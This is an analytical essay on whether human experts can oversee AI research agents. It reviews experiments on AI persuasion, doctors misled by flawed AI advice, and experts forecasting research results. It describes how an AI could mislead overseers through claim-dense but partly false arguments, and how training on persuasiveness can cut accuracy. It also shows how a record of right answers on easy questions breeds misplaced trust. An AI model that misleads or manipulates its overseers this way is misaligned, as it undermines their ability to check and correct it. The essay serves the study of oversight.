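In one condition, the researchers told a model to make things up. Its accuracy fell a little further but it became no more persuasive, so the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. They look more like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. An agent could therefore mislead an overseer this way without intending to deceive.

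Bowkis and colleagues worry that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest, and one part of the study bears on this. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. They then had the first model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. With two open models from Meta's Llama family, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Selecting for what convinces people therefore reduced accuracy, as the argument predicts, but not by much. However, the listeners were members of the public. Expert reviewers would penalise more of the false claims, and a system trained on their approval might lose less accuracy, or lose it only in places where they don't look. Training also doesn't have to reduce accuracy.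 Another method, training a model to imitate conversations that had persuaded people, raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the model reliably more persuasive.

Members of the public hardly noticed the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the 2026 experiments whether their partner had lied or made things up, the answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An expert would surely recognise some false claims about her own field, but how many would depend on what she knows, and neither study used experts as listeners.

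### Quiz questions with known answers

Quiz questions have known answers, so an experimenter can tell whether persuasion left people better or worse informed, which isn't possible with questions of policy. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. The others discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now two years old. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

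| Persuader | Accuracy alone | After arguments for the right answer | After arguments for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (second experiment) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. It argued for the right answer about half the time, so its partners averaged roughly 69% overall, no better than people who worked alone. DeepSeek's partners averaged about 71%, compared with 75% for people who worked without it. Someone who could tell good arguments from bad would have gained on the half of the questions where the AI was right and lost nothing on the rest.

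Discussing the questions with an AI made people report more confidence in their answers than working alone or with a human persuader did, but it did not make them more accurate. The same combination caused the harm in the example of the overconfident expert.

These figures still suggest that knowledge protects people. Claude's arguments for the right answer corrected roughly two in five of the answers that would have been wrong without help (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points), while its arguments for the wrong answer overturned only about one in five of those that would have been right (15.1 of 70.2). This assumes that nobody moved away from the side Claude argued for. Many of the right answers must also have been lucky guesses, since a guess between two options is right half the time. People who actually knew the answer were therefore probably persuaded less often than one time in five.

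Roughly a third of the questions in the first experiment were about the future, and the AI appeared to change people's accuracy less on these than on the rest. Leaving them out makes its effects larger, at about 14 points up and 19 points down. But Liu and colleagues decided which answers about the future counted as right by extending a recent two-week trend, which did not always continue. Scoring people against answers that are sometimes wrong would shrink the apparent effects, whatever happened to their judgement. The scoring is therefore too uncertain for the difference to count against the idea that open questions leave people more exposed, and the quiz takers weren't experts.

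People could also learn about their partner as the quiz went on. At the first question, Claude's partners sided with it about 13 percentage points more often than other quiz takers sided with human persuaders, and that gap shrank by about a point with each further question. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, on which agreement fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz. When Claude argued for the right answer, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern. So people became better protected against the AI's bad arguments rather than just more stubborn, since they did not become noticeably worse at accepting its good ones.

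A further analysis suggests how some of them did it. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one agreed with Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Apparently they had noticed that Claude was wrong about something they knew, and trusted it less on other questions. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and people who keep their answers may differ from others in other ways. Still, participants who held out against a human persuader's wrong argument showed no such drop.

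An overseer could do this deliberately by asking an agent to argue about questions she has already settled. This was a fair test in the quiz because a random draw made Claude equally unreliable on every kind of question. A research agent is likely to be much more reliable on established facts than on open problems, since the facts were in its training data. If she tests it only on what she knows, she'll learn that it is usually right about things she could have checked anyway, and she may then trust it too much on questions she can't check.

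### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experimenters can test experts on settled questions by giving doctors cases with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

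Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

The harm per error was probably greater than this, because the averages cover all six cases and only three had errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points, twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been even greater.

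The comparison group received good advice, however, so part of the difference may reflect help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. Two other studies compared bad advice with no advice and found that bad advice lowered accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in JAMA by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which predictions from systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with no AI help.

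These studies show that experts make errors when given bad advice, but without a comparison group that knows less, they can't show how much expertise helps. An older study comes closer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

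The review gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column shows the protection score calculated from those shares. Each score is a minimum, because the calculation treats every wrong rating as acceptance of the wrong suggestion, and some ratings may have been wrong for other reasons.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Protection, at least |
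|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.06 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |

With good suggestions, the most experienced group beat the least experienced by less than three points. With bad suggestions the gap was nearly 26 points, so expertise helped most when the advice was wrong, which is when an overseer needs it. Yet even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong, compared with fewer than one in five when the suggestion was right.

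In the quiz, people caught the AI making mistakes and came to trust it less. The radiologists saw the AI give correct suggestions on the first ten mammograms before it made a mistake, which gave them some reason to trust it. Similarly, an overseer who has checked an agent's first ten results and found them all correct has reason to trust the eleventh to the extent that it resembles the first ten.

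The radiologists, however, saw only a category on a screen and heard no argument, so the study measured deference to a supposed machine more than persuasion. An explanation might make wrong advice more convincing, or it might give an expert something to find fault with. So far, explanations seem to help only slightly, if at all. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, as AuntMinnieEurope reports it, adding explanations to the biased predictions reduced the loss from over 11 points to about 9. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's diagnosis of a rare blood disease and then the reasoning behind it. When the model's response was biased, the physicians' answers often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. That study's estimates are very uncertain (the confidence interval for one odds ratio runs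 from about 6 to nearly 5,900), so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Experts often got these medical questions wrong, even though all of the questions had answers. This counts against any simple version of the idea that expertise protects people on settled matters. But even when a case has an established diagnosis, the physician may not know it and has to work it out. In the Pakistani trial, she had about twelve minutes per case. The overseer who rejects the claim about the probe's false alarms is in a stronger position because she already knows the rule. Expertise probably protects best when the expert already knows the answer, less well when she could work it out with some effort, and least when nobody has worked it out yet.

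The doctors' results fit the first two steps of that ordering, and one finding hints at the third. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Unsettled questions are the extreme case, but it is a guess that the pattern extends from difficult diagnoses to questions nobody can answer.

### An experiment that would test the claim

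The claim about expertise depends on both who is listening and whether the question is settled, and none of the experiments above varied both. The large political studies tested the public on questions without settled answers, the quiz tested the public on questions that mostly had answers, and the medical trials tested experts on cases with a known diagnosis. The missing experiment would have experts hear arguments about questions that are open to them but whose answers the researchers can still mark.

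Researchers could use unpublished results to test how well an AI system persuades experts on unsettled questions. Suppose a laboratory has tested whether a certain training method makes a model less sycophantic but has not yet released the result. The experimenters know the answer, but the question is still open for everyone else, including the leading specialists, because they can't remember the answer, look it up or ask a colleague. Researchers have already asked experts to predict results of this kind, so the basic method is practical. The new experiment would add an AI system that tries to persuade the experts toward or away from the right prediction.

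The participants would be alignment researchers and people with no research experience. Half of the questions would concern published results that specialists accept, and half would concern unpublished ones. For each question, a random draw would determine which side the AI argues. Participants would state a probability before and after the conversation. The AI should not know the unpublished results either, or its arguments for the right answer might contain details that only someone who had seen the data would know.

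The score would measure how far a participant moves towards the truth. Suppose the method did reduce sycophancy. A participant who goes from 40% to 60% after the AI argues that it did has moved 20 points towards the truth, and one who goes from 40% to 25% after the AI argues the opposite has moved 15 points away. The AI must argue both sides, because someone who simply followed an AI that was always right would look like an excellent judge.

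Measuring only how far people move would be misleading for the published results, though. A researcher who is already 98% sure of the right answer can gain only two points from a good argument but could lose 98 to a bad one. Her average change will be close to zero at best, and she would look worse on the questions she knows than on the ones she doesn't. The experimenters should therefore also record how accurate people are at the end, and report separately how much accuracy they lose when the AI argues for the wrong side.

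With both measures, the experiment could distinguish the three meanings of "protects less": researchers make more errors, their lead over non-researchers is smaller, or they only change their minds more often.

Two problems could spoil the comparison. Some researchers may not know a published result, just as the physicians did not know the diagnoses, but a short test beforehand would identify these cases. The unpublished questions may also be harder. The best remedy is to ask the same questions before the results come out and again a year or two later, with different researchers, after the field has accepted the results. The questions would then differ only in whether they were settled.

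The quiz results suggest giving some participants only published questions or only unpublished ones. Participants who get both could catch the AI giving wrong answers to the published questions and discount its arguments on the rest. Separating the questions would show how well people judge an argument when they have no other evidence about the AI. Other participants should get both kinds, because an overseer could also judge an AI by its answers to published questions. A third group could talk to an AI that is right about every published result and wrong about half of the unpublished ones. This would test whether an honest record on easy questions makes people less skeptical, as the first ten mammograms were designed to do.

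The number of people needed is large but not unreasonable. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. A hundred researchers with 12 questions each would supply 1,200 conversations, or 300 for each combination of published or unpublished result and right or wrong side. Recruiting that many alignment researchers for a day or two might be the hardest part.

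Unpublished results are also an imperfect answer key, because some of them will be wrong. If one in ten is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the researchers' own, a researcher who is right 80% of the time will appear to be right only 74% of the time. She would seem to do worse on unpublished results than on published ones even if her judgement were equally good on both. The experimenters could reduce the problem by using only results that a second laboratory has reproduced, but this wouldn't help if both laboratories had misunderstood what they were measuring, as in the neurotransmitter example.

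A more basic limit is that unpublished results exist only for questions somebody found a way to answer, so the test questions would come from the part of alignment research where experiments work. They could cover whether a probe does better on a somewhat larger model, but not whether it will work on models that nobody has built, whether a benchmark measures honesty, or which line of research deserves ten more people. They also could not cover the long-run risks from AI that experts have debated, where an answer may be decades away. If researchers were easily misled about unpublished results, they would probably do no better on these harder questions. If they resisted the bad arguments, that would be good news about questions that experiments can answer, but it would not show whether they could do the same on the harder ones.

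The conversations would also be much shorter than those in real research projects. An agent that has worked on a project for a week has run the experiments, chosen which results to show and written the summary that the overseer reads before any argument begins. Experimenters could easily imitate part of this by giving the AI the laboratory's earlier data and letting it decide what to present. They would find it harder to reproduce the overseer's stake in the project, or the months in which she and the agent have come to share the same assumptions.

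## How well experts judge research before the result is known

Several groups have run this experiment without the AI system that argues for one side. They asked experts to judge untested research ideas or to predict results they hadn't seen. The results show how well experts can judge such questions before anyone tries to persuade them.

### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. To get human judgements for comparison, they recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. A system built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1, for what a language model typically produces, to 5, for what a full-time safety researcher might propose. They also rated their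 confidence for each set of three as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Two separate pairs of judges assessed every proposal, so Baig and colleagues could measure *inter-rater agreement*, or how often one pair's preferences matched the other's. Two people who chose between proposals by flipping coins would agree half the time.

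| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion (comparisons) | Agreement after discussion (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The researchers' first judgements agreed 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, a drop small enough to be noise. Only the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion did clearly better than chance.

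That last result is encouraging, but it is based on 58 comparisons. Even if they were all independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%, and they aren't fully independent because one researcher supplied 30 of them. That researcher's agreement was 59% across all first judgements and 62% for confident judgements after discussion, so most of the improvement came from the six other people, who supplied the remaining 28 comparisons.

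After discussion, agreement went down at two of the three levels of confidence, whereas it should have gone up at all three if discussion simply made people better judges. Perhaps talking mainly helped the researchers sort their opinions, so that they kept strong confidence for the ones that had survived a colleague's objections. Baig and colleagues also averaged the scores the two partners gave before their discussion, and got 57% agreement. This suggests that the conversation added something that averaging did not, although the numbers are too small to be sure. An overseer who is unsure about a proposal might therefore learn more from talking with a colleague for an hour than from seeing the colleague's score.

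Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. One of the two researchers had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Both found the text confusing in 6%. Another 5% were about how well a proposal answered the question, and the rest fitted none of these categories.

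Roughly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or missing knowledge, which a careful colleague can correct even when nobody knows the answer to the research question. An experiment could in principle settle the disagreements about what will happen, but not those about what matters. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other but kept their rankings.

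### Why 77% agreement is not 77% accuracy

On the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues put expert human performance at 77%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and most of the others did no better than chance. The "correct" answer to each question is one researcher's preference, and the 77% is an estimate of how often other researchers shared it. It doesn't measure how often experts picked the better proposal, which is unknown because nobody has carried out the proposals.

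The benchmark also consists of pairs on which researchers were likely to agree. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was highly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, which they cut to 92 so that no proposal appeared more than ten times. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of them.

In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different research questions, and often no suitable second researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore compared two scores, one for each proposal, drawn at random from researchers who had rated that proposal without discussing it with the first researcher. This gave a clear preference in 85 pairs, and that preference matched the first researcher's 77% of the time. They think the method slightly understates real agreement, since people use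 a five-point scale differently. Other ways of cutting the list down to 92 pairs would have given agreement between 70% and 82%.

These choices make sense for a test of whether a model can predict researchers' clearest preferences, but they don't show that an overseer would pick the better proposal 77% of the time.

Agreement does set some limits on accuracy. If one of two proposals really is better, two researchers who disagree about them can't both be right. At 53% agreement they disagree on 47% of pairs, so at least 23.5% of their judgements must be wrong. One can say more by assuming that each researcher is right with probability *p* and that their errors are independent. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

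$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For agreement of 53%, *p* is about 62%, and for 68% it is 80%. But researchers' errors are probably not independent. If all ten had learned from the same few mentors to like the same kind of project, they would agree more often than this without being right more often. (The formula also can't distinguish people who are right 62% of the time from people who are wrong 62% of the time.)

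Two features of the study may have made agreement unusually hard. The same AI system wrote all the proposals and filtered them several times, so they were fairly similar in quality. Of all scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3. The researchers also sometimes judged topics outside their specialty. Baig and colleagues recommend matching researchers to narrower areas in future studies, and caution that ten researchers may not represent the field.

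The AI models' weak scores matter for a test mentioned earlier, in which a Claude model compared next steps proposed by humans and other Claude models for a research project. If models predict experts' preferences only slightly better than chance, a model's judgment is a poor substitute for an expert's. Some of the models' errors clearly came from giving too much credit to proposals that answered the research question closely, although they were told to ignore this.

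### When later experiments supplied the answer

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, could measure accuracy as well as agreement. They collected pairs of methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, that published papers had compared on at least three benchmarks, and removed the results from the descriptions. The task was to say which method had won on most of the benchmarks.

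Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment. Five people judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. About 68% of them had published on the topic they were judging.

The panel majority picked the better method for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what guessing would produce. An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task got 29 right, or 64.4%. The best researchers on each topic scored 60% combined, but Wen and colleagues chose them by their results on the same 45 pairs, so some were probably just lucky.

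The panels judged only 45 pairs and got 22 right, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and they may be somewhat better than chance. Wen and colleagues also describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset of their test questions, though they don't explain what made them challenging. Their own system got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which covered other areas of AI too, and did much worse on the 45. The experts would probably have scored higher on an easier selection.

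The trained system's 77% accuracy shows that the descriptions contained something that helped it predict the winner. If the outcomes of AI experiments were mostly luck, nobody could predict them, and the experts' failure to do so would not reflect badly on their judgement. The system may have relied partly on peculiarities of published papers. For example, papers usually report that a new method beats older ones, so a system could score well by working out which method was new. Wen and colleagues found that its accuracy didn't depend on which idea was newer, but they can't exclude other shortcuts. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, where it had less chance of using such shortcuts, it was right 63.6% of the time.

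The system's training fits Kahneman and Klein's conclusions about how people acquire good judgement. The underlying model, GPT-4.1, started at chance and reached 77% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs, each labelled with the winner. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, using its own explanations as examples, it stayed at chance. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later had more success with explanations in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. On a separate set of questions, their much smaller model scored 77% when it learned only from outcomes and 71% when it also learned to give reasons. GPT-5 scored 61% without special training. In both studies, the best predictor had seen the results of thousands of comparisons, which is far more feedback than a researcher gets when each project takes months.

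The NLP panels also show that agreement can be misleading. Individual researchers sided with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, about as often as reviewers at a large AI conference agree on whether to accept a paper. This figure overstates their consensus because each person's vote counts towards the majority. Five people flipping coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers agreed somewhat more often than that, but they did not reach the right answer more often than chance.

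The researchers on the panels may have shared a liking for mathematics. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had lost. The panels often chose it anyway, while the trained system did not make this error. Pairs selected this way will count against anyone who favours complex methods, even someone whose preference helps when the complex method wins. But the panels' overall accuracy was at chance, so there is no sign that the preference helped them.

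This finding comes closest to persuasion of any in these studies, because the mathematics made a method look better without making it work better. An agent trained on reviewers' approval could easily learn to add impressive-looking equations to a proposal.

### Ideas before and after somebody carried them out

Reading about a finished project with its results removed is still different from judging a proposal. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed 43 proposals through to results. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that argued with people in the quiz experiment, had produced the other 24. Expert reviewers had scored all of them in an earlier study without knowing whether each came from a person or the AI system. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher interested in the topic,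 who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing each idea's source.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

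Before the projects were carried out, reviewers rated the AI's ideas over a point higher than the human ones for expected effectiveness. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ones, although with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The drop in the AI ideas' effectiveness scores is much clearer, at 1.9 points compared with almost nothing for the human ideas.

The first scores were also of little use for picking out the best ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The AI ideas that reviewers had first found most exciting tended to become the less exciting papers (a correlation of −0.32). These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 20 ideas. Different people also gave the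 second scores, so the match would have been imperfect even if the experiments had revealed nothing new.

The later scores are still opinions, and a good idea can score poorly because someone carried it out badly. But the second group of reviewers could see the results, and their effectiveness score depended on whether the method had beaten established alternatives. That makes the effectiveness score much closer to ground truth than the first reviewers' expectations.

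Most of what the first reviewers missed concerned the experiments. They seldom commented on the choice of metrics, missing comparisons with other methods or the cost of computing, all of which came up once there was a paper to read. They often assumed the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. One reviewer said, "This is pretty hard to predict," and made a favourable verdict conditional on the experiments succeeding.

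Reviewers credited some of the AI's proposals for work that would be expensive to do. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who took on the project used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human ratings. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in six of the AI's ideas, including this one, and in none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left out these six, the scores of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ones.

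Expert reviewers in this study overrated the AI's ideas more than the human ones, without knowing which they were reading. This provides part of the comparison with human research that Bowkis and colleagues' argument lacked. But the study covers only proposals for new ways of prompting language models, and the AI dates from 2024.

Later evidence from Baig and colleagues is less clear. In one comparison, safety researchers preferred AI-written proposals to reworded human ones about half the time. The two kinds may have been equally good, or the researchers may have been unable to tell which were better, since they also agreed with one another only about half the time. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the selection round for a real research fellowship. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them, and they ranked 37th and last out of 74.

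### Neuroscientists did better than chance

Experts in another field, neuroscience, had more success. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts (the summaries that open scientific papers) from a neuroscience journal and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but different results, such as a decrease in activity where the original had an increase. They asked 171 neuroscientists which version was real.

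The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time across 1,011 answers, which is well above what guessing would produce. Their accuracy was 66.2% on the 20% of answers for which they rated their own expertise highest, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%.

The neuroscience task was probably easier than the one Wen and colleagues set. Somebody had to invent its false results and fit them into text written for the true ones, which may leave traces. Wen and colleagues call the task easy, since even a small language model can score above 80% on it with some extra training. But neuroscientists may also have more established facts to go on than people comparing two new ways of training a language model.

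The neuroscientists' judgement was useful even though the models were more accurate. The neuroscientists were right more often when they felt more confident, and the questions they found difficult differed from the ones the models got wrong. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used both facts to combine the answers of people and models on a further set of abstracts, giving more weight to confident answers. Adding a person improved every team of models they tried, but the improvement was not reliable when they ignored confidence.

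An overseer could be worth consulting even if she predicts results less well than the agents she supervises, provided that she makes different mistakes from theirs and that her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy on the kind of question at hand. For neuroscience abstracts, her confidence can be checked against the known results. The strong-confidence judgements in *TASTE* have been checked only against whether other researchers agreed, which is a weaker test.

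### How large the expert advantage can be

None of these four groups put the same questions to non-experts, but we can estimate the expert advantage by comparing experts with someone who guesses. On a question with two possible answers, a guesser is right half the time. The neuroscientists did about 13 percentage points better than that, and the NLP panels did no better. On a settled fact that only experts know, the advantage could be as much as 50 points. The neuroscientists' advantage over actual non-experts would be larger than 13 points only if non-experts did worse than guessing, perhaps because something like impressive mathematics misled them. It would be smaller if non-experts knew enough to do better than guessing.

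Social science research does include the missing comparison. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied a website where people predict the results of studies. The site collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects between 2020 and 2024, and DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of those projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. More confident people were less accurate, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found. The average of all the forecasts predicted the results quite well, though it tended to overestimate the effects.

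*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends such as life satisfaction and political polarization. On average, their forecasts were no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The public's combined forecasts were hard to beat because combining hundreds of forecasts cancels out many individual errors. Scientists did better on topics they had expertise in. That conflicts with DellaVigna and Vivalt's result, but predicting societal trends may draw on different knowledge from predicting the result of one experiment. Both studies suggest that experts have a fairly small advantage on such questions, at least in the social sciences, but they don't show that the advantage is smaller than on settled questions, because neither study asked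 the same people about settled facts.

Experts may be very good at rejecting hopeless ideas that would fool a non-expert, but these studies wouldn't show it because they tested plausible ones. The methods that Wen and colleagues compared had mostly appeared in conference papers, and the *TASTE* proposals had been through several rounds of filtering. This skill would help an overseer if her agents often proposed bad ideas. If they usually proposed plausible ones, she would mostly face the harder task of choosing among them, though she would have more than nine minutes to do it and could ask for a small trial before committing months of work.

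These studies show what many of the experts would have believed before hearing an argument, but not how easily an AI system could have changed their minds, because nobody argued with them. Someone who can't tell which of two methods will work better should give each a probability of about 50%. In the earlier example of an expert who catches half of all bad arguments, a convincing argument should raise her probability from 50% to 64%. If she believes she catches nine in ten, it raises it to 90%.

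## Whether experts can judge an argument without knowing the answer

Someone who can't predict which of two methods will work may still notice a flaw in the argument for one of them. If experts do this well, their poor record at predicting results matters less.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They study what they call *conceptual questions*, such as whether humans have free will. Nobody can realistically establish the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by debating. The dataset also covers ethics, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally). They think people can judge an argument on such a question more easily than its conclusion. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but the two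 sides often agree on which arguments are important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

The dataset pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, and experts score each critique from 0 to 1. A critique is an argument, so the experts do roughly what an overseer does when she reads an agent's case against her decision.

### Aunt Dahlia and the hidden "ought"

One text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, to reach a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. (The names come from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels.) The logic is valid, and both premises look like plain statements of fact.

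Two critiques make the objection that a premise is really a moral claim, each about a different premise. The first is about the premise describing what Aunt Dahlia believes, because it contains the word "ought". This objection is mistaken, since the premise is only about her belief and could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The second is about the premise that all her beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

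Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so raters who looked only at the conclusion would have scored them about equally. These raters told them apart by checking the steps. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9.

The raters follow a rubric with seven scores. *Centrality* measures how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and *strength* measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Both critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument scored 1 for centrality, because the argument fails if either premise contains a moral claim, but the bad one scored almost 0 for strength. The product of the two scores is the share of their confidence that people who found the position convincing should lose. For example, suppose a text says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z is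 75% likely. A critique that disproves X lowers the probability of Z to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is about a third. The other five scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and overall quality.

An overseer could use the same rubric to score objections to the agent's argument that its deception probe will keep improving on larger models. The rubric gives little credit for calling a plausible claim unjustified without giving a reason, so objecting only that the trend might not continue would score close to zero. Pointing out that false alarms have risen in other experiments when new data differed from the detector's training data would score much higher, because it identifies a way the trend could break. The overseer can tell which objection is better without knowing whether the trend will continue.

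### Six raters and 52 critiques

The dataset in the 2025 paper has 951 critiques of 442 texts, with 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, so the dataset mostly records one person's judgement. To test whether others would agree with her, Cooper and colleagues had six raters score a random sample of 52 critiques. Four rated all 52, one rated 43 and one rated 23. They first scored the critiques without seeing each other's scores, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

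The measure of disagreement is a weighted average of the differences (Δ) between two sets of scores:

$$\text{distance} = 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

Cooper rated the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1 and matched her other ratings, so its distance from her was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The human rater who disagreed with her most was only 0.045 away.

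The table shows average distances from the mean of everyone's final scores. Each range runs from the closest rater to the farthest.

| | All 52 critiques | The 23 that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' first scores | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters' final scores | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The first scores are more informative because the raters gave them independently. Even these differed from the final mean by only about a tenth of the scale, and on the full sample every rater's first scores were closer to that mean than the scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time.

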